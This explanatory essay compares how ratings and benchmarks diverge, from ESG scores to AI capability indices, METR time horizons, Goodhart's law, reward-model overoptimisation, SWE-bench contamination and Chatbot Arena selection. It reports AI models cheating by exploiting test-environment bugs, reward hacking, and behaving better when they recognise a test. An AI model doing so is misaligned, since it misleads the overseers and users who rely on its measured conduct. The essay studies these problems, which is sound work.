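Differences in scope account for most of the disagreement between the KLD and MSCI ratings. MSCI bought KLD in 2010, so the two ratings probably use much the same data, but MSCI also scores how exposed a company is to each issue, which no other rater does.

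#### Why the weights matter so little

The raters' weights differ a lot. KLD's three most important categories are climate risk, product safety and pay, and none of them is among Moody's top three. Such differences can change few ratings if companies that do well in one category tend to do well in the others, because similar scores average to about the same result whatever the weights.

Berg and colleagues found that a rater with a good opinion of a company tends to score it higher across categories, which they call the *rater effect*. Knowing which company a score belongs to explains 22% of the variation in category scores, and also knowing who rated the company raises that to 38%. The increase is still 15 percentage points when the analysis allows for companies being better in some categories than in others. They suggest that this may happen because analysts specialise in companies instead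 of topics, so their general opinion of a company affects each score they give it.

The rater effect also means that measurement divergence is partly systematic, so an investor can't average it away by adding more categories from the same rater.

#### How firm the split is

The boundary between scope and measurement depends on how finely the researchers divide the categories. If they had counted only identical indicators as the same attribute, scope would have explained all of the divergence. With 26 broader categories taken from an accounting-standards body, measurement's share rose to 60%. In another decomposition, based on regression, scope was as important as measurement. An MIT Sloan article reports 50.1% for measurement, 36.7% for scope and 13.2% for weight, apparently from an earlier version of the study. Weight came last each time, so its ranking is more reliable than the exact shares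 of 56% for measurement and 38% for scope.

Scope and weight are part of how a rater defines good conduct. Measurement divergence is harder to interpret. Staff turnover and court cases are both reasonable signs of how a company treats its workers, so raters who choose different ones may not have made a mistake. But public records show whether the same person is chair and chief executive, and the raters' scores for that correlated at only 0.59. At least one rater probably had wrong or outdated information.

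### Two composite scores for AI models

Developers and journalists often compare AI models by a composite score, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Two of the best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Like the ESG ratings, they differ in scope, measurement and weight, but they also differ in how they handle missing results.

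| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 59 (September 2026) | 9 (November 2026) |
| Source of scores | Epoch AI, other leaderboards and developers | Artificial Analysis's own tests |
| Settings | Highest score across settings | Standard conditions |
| Combination | A statistical model infers how informative each benchmark is | A weighted average with weights chosen in advance |

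#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch borrowed its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach for AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

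Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

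Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the formula creates them. If $p$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ the typical noise in a benchmark's results, Epoch's assumptions imply that the information a score gives about capability is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha_b^2\, p(1-p)}{4\sigma_b^2}.$$

A score near 50% is therefore about five times as informative as a score near 95% on the same benchmark. Steeper benchmarks also count for more. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. With equal noise, an ARC-AGI score would count nearly seven times as much as a WeirdML score for a model whose ability is near that difficulty. The weights depend on the model because a benchmark that separates weak models well may barely separate strong ones.

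Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, ranging from old reading tests to chess puzzles and research mathematics. A model needs at least four scores to appear in the index. Epoch can compare models with different sets of scores, so a developer could gain by publishing only flattering results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this problem and says that Epoch also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report bad results too. Because every estimate depends on all the others, a model's index value can change even if nobody retests it.

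#### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a simpler calculation. The company, which tests and compares AI models, takes a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25%. Coding's 25%, for example, is split between FrontierCode 2.0 at 15% and Terminal-Bench 4.0 at 10%.

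Even with fixed weights, the scaling of each score matters. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from pairwise contests as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with

$$\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

and gives the result a weight of 15%. A model that gains 100 Elo points thus gains 0.75 points on the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same improvement would have been worth 1.5 points, although the published weight would still be 15%. Epoch avoids this particular choice by leaving out Elo-style benchmarks.

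Changing the list of tests has large effects on the scores. These are the results for three models before and after Artificial Analysis revised its index in the summer of 2026:

| Model | July or August | September (version 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |

Opus 5's score on Artificial Analysis's index fell 12 points in a month because the new tests were harder, according to the announcements of versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in the same order, but Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 shrank from three points to one, while Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from one point in July to three. Leads of that size can depend on which tests are in the index.

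By November the index had changed again. Evaluations that were not in the June version in any form made up 55% of the total. The combined weight of coding and science had also risen, from 40% in version 4.3 (September) to 50% in version 5 (November). Suppose one model is 10 points better than another in those two categories and 9 points worse in everything else. It would be 1.4 points behind with the September weights and half a point ahead with the November ones.

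#### Where the two indices disagree

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index, at 167, but tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, at 53. This disagreement is mild, and noise or rounding could account for it.

The two indices share few tests. Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode appear in both, but mostly in different versions or with different questions. Epoch includes ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and research mathematics, while Artificial Analysis bases 5% of its total on how rarely a model makes up an answer. A model that is unusually good at visual puzzles, or that makes up answers unusually rarely, could therefore do much better on one index than on the other. Epoch also uses the highest score across settings, which makes its index closer to a measure of best achievable performance.

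Agreement between the indices would be less reassuring than it looks. The strongest models tend to do well on most benchmarks, so almost any mix of benchmarks will rank them near the top. If developers train on or towards popular benchmarks, scores on both indices will also rise.

### Ratings of AI companies

People also rate the companies that make the models, and these ratings resemble ESG ratings even more closely. In July 2025, two organisations published ratings of AI companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, had a panel of experts grade 33 indicators for its *AI Safety Index*. The indicators covered topics such as present-day harms, planning for extreme risks, governance and openness. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated how well companies identify, analyse and manage risks.

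| Company | *AI Safety Index* | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Meta | D | 22% |

SaferAI and the *AI Safety Index* both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and neither rated any company highly. They disagreed most about Meta, which SaferAI ranked third and the *AI Safety Index* ranked last of these five, slightly behind xAI. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.70. With only five companies, two random orders would match at least that well about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of agreement.

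SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute may differ over Meta because SaferAI concentrated on risk management, while the Institute also graded companies on matters such as harm to current users. Confirming this would require separating the indicators, as Berg and colleagues did. Both organisations also relied heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes good policies but ignores them could do well in both assessments.

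### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, uses a statistical curve to calculate its headline measure, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

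METR first finds out how long skilled people take to complete each of its tasks, or estimates this where nobody has been timed. Most of the tasks involve software. It then has the model attempt each task several times, and fits the curve

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

The fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$ are those that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. Epoch's index uses the same kind of curve, but Epoch has to infer each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, while METR uses the time humans take.

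A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks, 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably do an hour's work.

#### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

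| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success raises the time-horizon estimate at least 24-fold. Epoch once observed that five points on its index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 23 points, more than the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on the index.

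The order of the three values is no accident. If a model has $a$ honest successes, $b$ honest failures and $c$ cheating attempts on some task, the three treatments give success rates that always satisfy

$$\frac{a}{a+b+c} \;\le\; \frac{a}{a+b} \;\le\; \frac{a+c}{a+b+c}.$$

The way cheating attempts are counted can change a model's time horizon much more than its success rate. As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheating attempts. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 67% if they are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. With a slope of 0.6, curves through these points reach 50% at about 10, 36 and 79 hours. The highest success rate is twice the lowest, but the longest horizon is about eight times the shortest because the curve uses a logarithmic scale for time.

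How to count attempts in which the model cheated depends on the question. Counting them as failures shows how often the model completes tasks in the permitted way, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on its work. But this may underestimate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its honest attempts. If it mostly cheats when it is stuck, this makes the estimated horizon too long. Counting them as successes measures how often the model satisfies the scorer, which is a poor guide to its skill at the tasks.

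METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The choice of treatment may affect other numbers too, because METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks in Epoch's index.

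#### Too few long tasks

The interval for the middle value runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work at the upper limit. METR explains that discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model.

METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. It considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with these tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve fitted to its results crosses 50% at a task length beyond them, and the curve's assumed shape determines where.

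In the example above, an 80% success rate on 16-hour tasks gave a horizon of 79 hours with a slope of 0.6. With a slope of 0.4, the same success rate would give a horizon of 177 hours. Only tasks of 50 or 100 hours could show which slope was right.

In March 2026, METR corrected how it fitted its curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, even though the models' answers and how they were scored had not changed. This correction is small compared with the effect of cheating on Sol's result, and it hardly alters a trend in which horizons double within months. But it could reverse the order of two models with similar horizons.

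### Giving many analysts the same data

METR reported three values because one team analysed the data in three ways. Readers usually see only the analysis that one team chose, and can't tell what another competent team would have found. Some researchers have tested this by giving the same data to many teams. Any differences in the results then come from the analysts' decisions rather than from different samples. The error margin of a single analysis normally leaves out this variation.

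In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams to use the same data, on more than 2,000 players in four European countries, to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates of the *odds ratio*, where 1 means no difference between the two groups, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs explained much of the variation.

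Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) objected in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that the teams had not all answered the same question. One team might have asked whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards overall, and another whether referees treat them differently from other players who play in the same position and behave the same way. These questions have different answers if dark-skinned players more often play in positions where fouls are common. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed one question and reasoned carefully about which variables to adjust for, the results fell within a narrow range.

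This is definition divergence, and it accounts for a good part of the spread among the 29 teams' results. The original result is still a problem because the teams thought they were answering the question they had been given, and a reader of any single report would have thought so too.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022) describes a larger experiment, in which 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of their more than 1,200 statistical models showed a significant negative effect, 17% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no significant effect. The teams' recorded decisions, together with the researchers' expertise and beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

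The hypothesis was again rather loose. "Immigration" could mean the number of immigrants in a country or how fast that number is rising, and support for pensions may respond differently from support for unemployment benefits. Auspurg and Brüderl (2024) later argued that experiments of this kind can exaggerate the uncertainty of science if they don't separate different questions from different ways of answering the same question. They also pointed out that participants have less reason to be careful than researchers publishing their own work. Both objections are fair, but the unexplained variation suggests that small decisions can combine in ways that a list of decisions doesn't capture.

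The problem extends beyond social science. In *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Gould and colleagues gave 174 teams one or both of two biological datasets. Most teams agreed that blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, but their estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none. For a dataset on grass cover and eucalyptus seedlings, the average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the results were significant in one direction or the other. Analysts' choices seem to affect mainly the size of the estimate when the real effect is strong, but can also change its sign when the effect is weak.

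Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about different questions more directly in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*. They asked 146 teams how a US programme that gives work permits to some young undocumented immigrants had affected full-time employment. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. The table gives the range covered by the middle half of the estimates:

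| Round | What the teams shared | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question and raw data | 3.1 percentage points |
| 2 | The same, and a research design | 4.0 percentage points |
| 3 | The same, and cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points |

The spread grew slightly when the organisers prescribed the design, mainly because some teams did not follow it exactly. If differences in the question had caused most of the spread, it should have shrunk. It shrank only when the organisers also supplied cleaned data, so that teams no longer decided whom to include or how to code each answer. Even with the same question, design and cleaned data, half of the estimates lay outside a range of 2.4 points.

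## How a proxy drifts from its target once it is known and rewarded

A measure that tracked its target well when researchers chose it can stop doing so once people gain from a high value. People usually do care about the values. Investors buy shares in companies with good ratings, and AI developers advertise their benchmark scores. Differences in definitions, harnesses, scorers and analysts, by contrast, would produce different numbers even if nobody cared about the results.

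### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly. Each looked for a measure of the money supply that had moved closely with incomes and prices, and tried to control that instead. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measure a country had chosen. Britain had changed its approach in 1971, and Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) calls the experience troublesome.

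The economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited evidence. He adds that officials who set a goal also want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook other people's manipulation.

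The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means the proxy figure that people are told to reach, not the quantity it stands for.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying how governments judge social programmes. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely the number is to corrupt the activity it was supposed to monitor.

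One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Police could raise it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which corrupts only the number. They could also corrupt justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed. Similarly, Soviet factories made large nails when planners judged output by weight and small ones when planners counted items.

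Campbell thought school tests could be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but lose that value when the score became the aim. In Texarkana, a school programme paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to the test questions. They defended this by saying that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

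### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail when people select or optimise for it. The definitions below follow *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019).

- *Regressional*: the proxy and the target are imperfectly correlated, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a lucky error. A coach who chooses basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who aren't very good. The best of 20 models on a short test will usually do a little worse on a second one.
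- *Extremal*: the relationship holds for ordinary values and changes at extreme ones. A higher score on a programming benchmark may indicate better programming until a model has solved every sound task, after which it can gain only on the faulty ones.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the target are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the target. Informative answers may be both longer and better. Choosing answers for their length then produces longer answers that are no better.
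- *Adversarial*: someone who benefits from a high score manipulates it, as the Texarkana contractors did.

These mechanisms call for different remedies, but any of them could make a score rise while users notice no improvement. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, therefore treats the four categories as possible explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism.

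### How much of a lead is real

Regressional failure needs no cheating and no reaction from anyone. Write a model's score as

$$X = T + e,$$

where $T$ is its true ability and $e$ is the total error, including the definition gap, systematic error and noise. Suppose that across models, ability has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The errors are also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and are independent of ability. (An error that is the same for every model can be ignored here, since it cancels out of any lead.)

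Anyone who sees $X$ wants to know the expected value of $T$. For normal variables like these, the best prediction is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of $T$ and $X$ divided by the variance of $X$. The errors are independent of ability, so the covariance is $\tau^2$, and the variance of $X$ is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. Hence

$$E[T \mid X] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(X - \mu).$$

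With a true spread of 10 points and an error spread of 5, true differences account for 100/125, or 0.8, of the variance in scores. A model that scores 20 points above average is therefore about 16 points better than average. The same fraction applies when one model leads another by 20 points, because taking a difference doubles both variances.

If the errors have the same spread for every model, this shrinks the leads but doesn't change the order. If the spreads differ, the order can change. Suppose model A scores 20 points above average on a short, noisy test with an error spread of 15, and model B scores 12 points above average on a long test with an error spread of 5. A's expected advantage is 20 × 100/325, or about 6 points, and B's is 12 × 0.8, or nearly 10, so B is expected to be the better model despite its lower score.

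*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. But the correction needs $\sigma$, which evaluators usually estimate from repeated runs, and these show only the noise between runs. If some models were trained on the questions and others weren't, that difference belongs in $\sigma$ too, and an evaluator who leaves it out will shrink the leads too little.

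### When rare errors are very large

With normal errors, selecting more strictly always helps, though by less than the scores suggest. This changes if a few errors are enormous.

Suppose a model's answers have a true quality that averages 50 with a spread of 10, and the scorer's ordinary error has a spread of 5. One answer in a thousand, of no better quality than the rest, also triggers a bug that adds 100 points. Someone now keeps only the answers above a minimum score:

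| Minimum score | Share of kept answers that triggered the bug | Average true quality of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 50 |
| 70 | 3% | 69 |
| 85 | 53% | 64 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 50 |

A minimum score of 70 improves the average by 19 points. Raising the minimum to 100 eliminates the gain, because a legitimate answer almost never scores that high and nearly every answer that does has triggered the bug.

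Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(e > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

(The bug's error has an upper limit, so it isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it has the same effect over the range in the table.) If the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then under slightly stronger conditions

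$$\lim_{c\to\infty} E[T \mid T + e \ge c] = E[T].$$

Suppose a score is the sum of the target and an independent error. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, one of them is usually extreme and the other ordinary. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target is light-tailed, the extreme one is the error, so extreme selection on the score ends up no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is thin enough and the target has no upper limit, the expected target value grows without bound as selection becomes more extreme.

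In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the proxy too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it harms the target. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between proxy and target determines which law applies.

### Training a model on a proxy

AI developers optimise for a proxy when they train chat models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People judge a sample of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The chat model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

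Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy diverges from its target. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people as the target and trained smaller reward models on its labels as proxies. They then generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one that a small model scored highest. As they chose from more answers, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, then levelled off and in many cases fell.

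To compare amounts of selection, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the chat model would normally give. For the best of $n$ answers it is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

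where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, after which more selection makes the answers worse.

The experiment used models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. That limitation matters more now, because METR found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol exploit bugs in their test environments.

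Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same decline in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Developers also usually penalise the chat model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty offers little protection if the reward has a heavy tail. A model can then raise its average reward without limit, while barely changing its behaviour, by very rarely producing an answer whose reward is far too high.

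Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the results were consistent with light tails, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but the ones they found were so improbable, and their rewards so modest, that exploiting them would have taken a large change in behaviour and gained almost nothing. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee for light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers think is probably false in practice.

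### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the code without seeing the tests. A solution counts only if the tests written for the original human fix pass and no other tests break.

#### Release in 2024

Many SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three judging each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3%. In one discarded task, the tests required a warning with an exact wording that the bug report never mentioned.

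OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original benchmark with its best harness and scored 33.2% on the new one, though the model itself had not improved. Some of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should when impossible tasks are removed.

OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, since all of them came from public code.

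#### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. In one case,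 a human fix had resolved three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as Epoch's earlier estimate. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

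If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Models were therefore approaching the point where better programming could hardly raise their scores.

#### Signs of memorised answers

Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

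*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the human-written fix or the exact task text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced a code comment word for word.

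This is convincing evidence that each model had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many or how much this raised the scores. OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming, which goes further than its published evidence. Still, the effect could be large enough to matter, because the 31 near-impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month gain from 74.9% to 80.9%.

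Contamination and faulty tasks can together change a ranking. Suppose that 16.4% of tasks are faulty and can be passed only from memory. Model A solves 90% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 75%. Model B is worse at programming and solves 85% of the sound tasks, but it has memorized enough to pass half of the faulty ones, so it scores 79%, 4 points above Model A.

Memory isn't the only way for an answer to reach a model. A project's code comes with a record of later changes, including the human fix. Epoch deletes that later history and blocks internet access so that a model can't look up the solution. (Epoch's scores on this benchmark also rose when it improved its harness in February 2026, for reasons unrelated to memory or faulty tasks.)

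#### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination in that benchmark too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after about five months, reporting that roughly 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%).

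Some tests in SWE-bench Pro reject correct solutions, which lowers scores, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass, which raises them. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%.

The top-scoring model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could account for about 69 of these. The rest may have come from lucky guesses, memorized solutions, or tasks less broken than the engineers thought.

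#### How much of the progress was real

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, from 23.3%. Broken tasks could account for at most 34 of those points, and only if models went from failing every broken task to passing every one. At least 23 points must therefore come from tasks that the engineers did not find broken. Memorised answers or better harnesses could explain some of those 23 points. But OpenAI found little contamination in this benchmark, so a good part of the gain is probably real progress in programming.

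The same calculation gives a very different answer for the last six months of SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose 6 points, and faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so the whole gain could have come from them. The evidence doesn't show that it did, but the possibility means that nobody can use those 6 points as evidence of better programming.

A benchmark can therefore measure large improvements well at first and small ones poorly later. Many benchmarks have reached the later stage. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high *saturation*, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. Saturation this high was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old.

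Rewarding a proxy can also do some good. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed by John Pavlus in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but has studied why they still drove progress. A developer can raise a SWE-bench score by training on the answers or by building a system that programs better, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

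### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also raise its published score by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking now run by the company LMArena, visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the one they prefer. These votes are used to calculate Elo-style ratings.

Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the Arena's ranking favoured a few large companies because they could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. In one of their experiments, training on this data roughly doubled a model's win rate on a related test.

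Chance inflates the highest of 27 ratings, just as it inflates the best of several harness scores. If the versions are equally good and each rating has a random error of 10 points, the published rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that one developer's decision to submit more versions did not make the ranking unfair to the others. It also objected that the study's simulations treated the versions as equally good, when in reality some are better, and a developer that tests several and releases the best one gives users a better model.

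According to the selection formula, this disagreement depends on how much the versions' true ratings vary relative to the random error. Suppose the true ratings and the random error both have a spread of 10 points. The best of 27 versions will then score about 28 points above the average version, and half of that lead will be real. If the true spread is 5 points and the error stays the same, only a fifth of the lead will be real. LMArena is right that selection can find a better model, but the published rating will still be too high until new votes replace the ones the developer used to choose the model.

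If a developer tunes a model to please Arena voters, new votes won't correct its rating, since the next voters will probably like the same things. In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released ranked far lower. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta had not followed the existing policy as expected.

### Models that recognise a test

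In all of these cases, people or training methods put pressure on the score. A language model may also behave differently when it can tell a test from ordinary use. This matters most for safety tests, which are meant to show how a model behaves when nobody is checking.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $b$ of real situations of some kind. It recognises a share $r$ of the tests for this behaviour and always behaves well in those. The test then gives

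$$\text{observed rate} = (1 - r)\,b.$$

If a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations ($b$), but recognises 80% of tests ($r$) and behaves well in those, its observed rate of misbehaviour is 2%. A second model that misbehaves in 4% of real situations and never recognises a test would have an observed rate of 4%. The second model would look twice as bad as the first, although it misbehaves less than half as often in real situations.

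Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Human judges did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an agent using tools.

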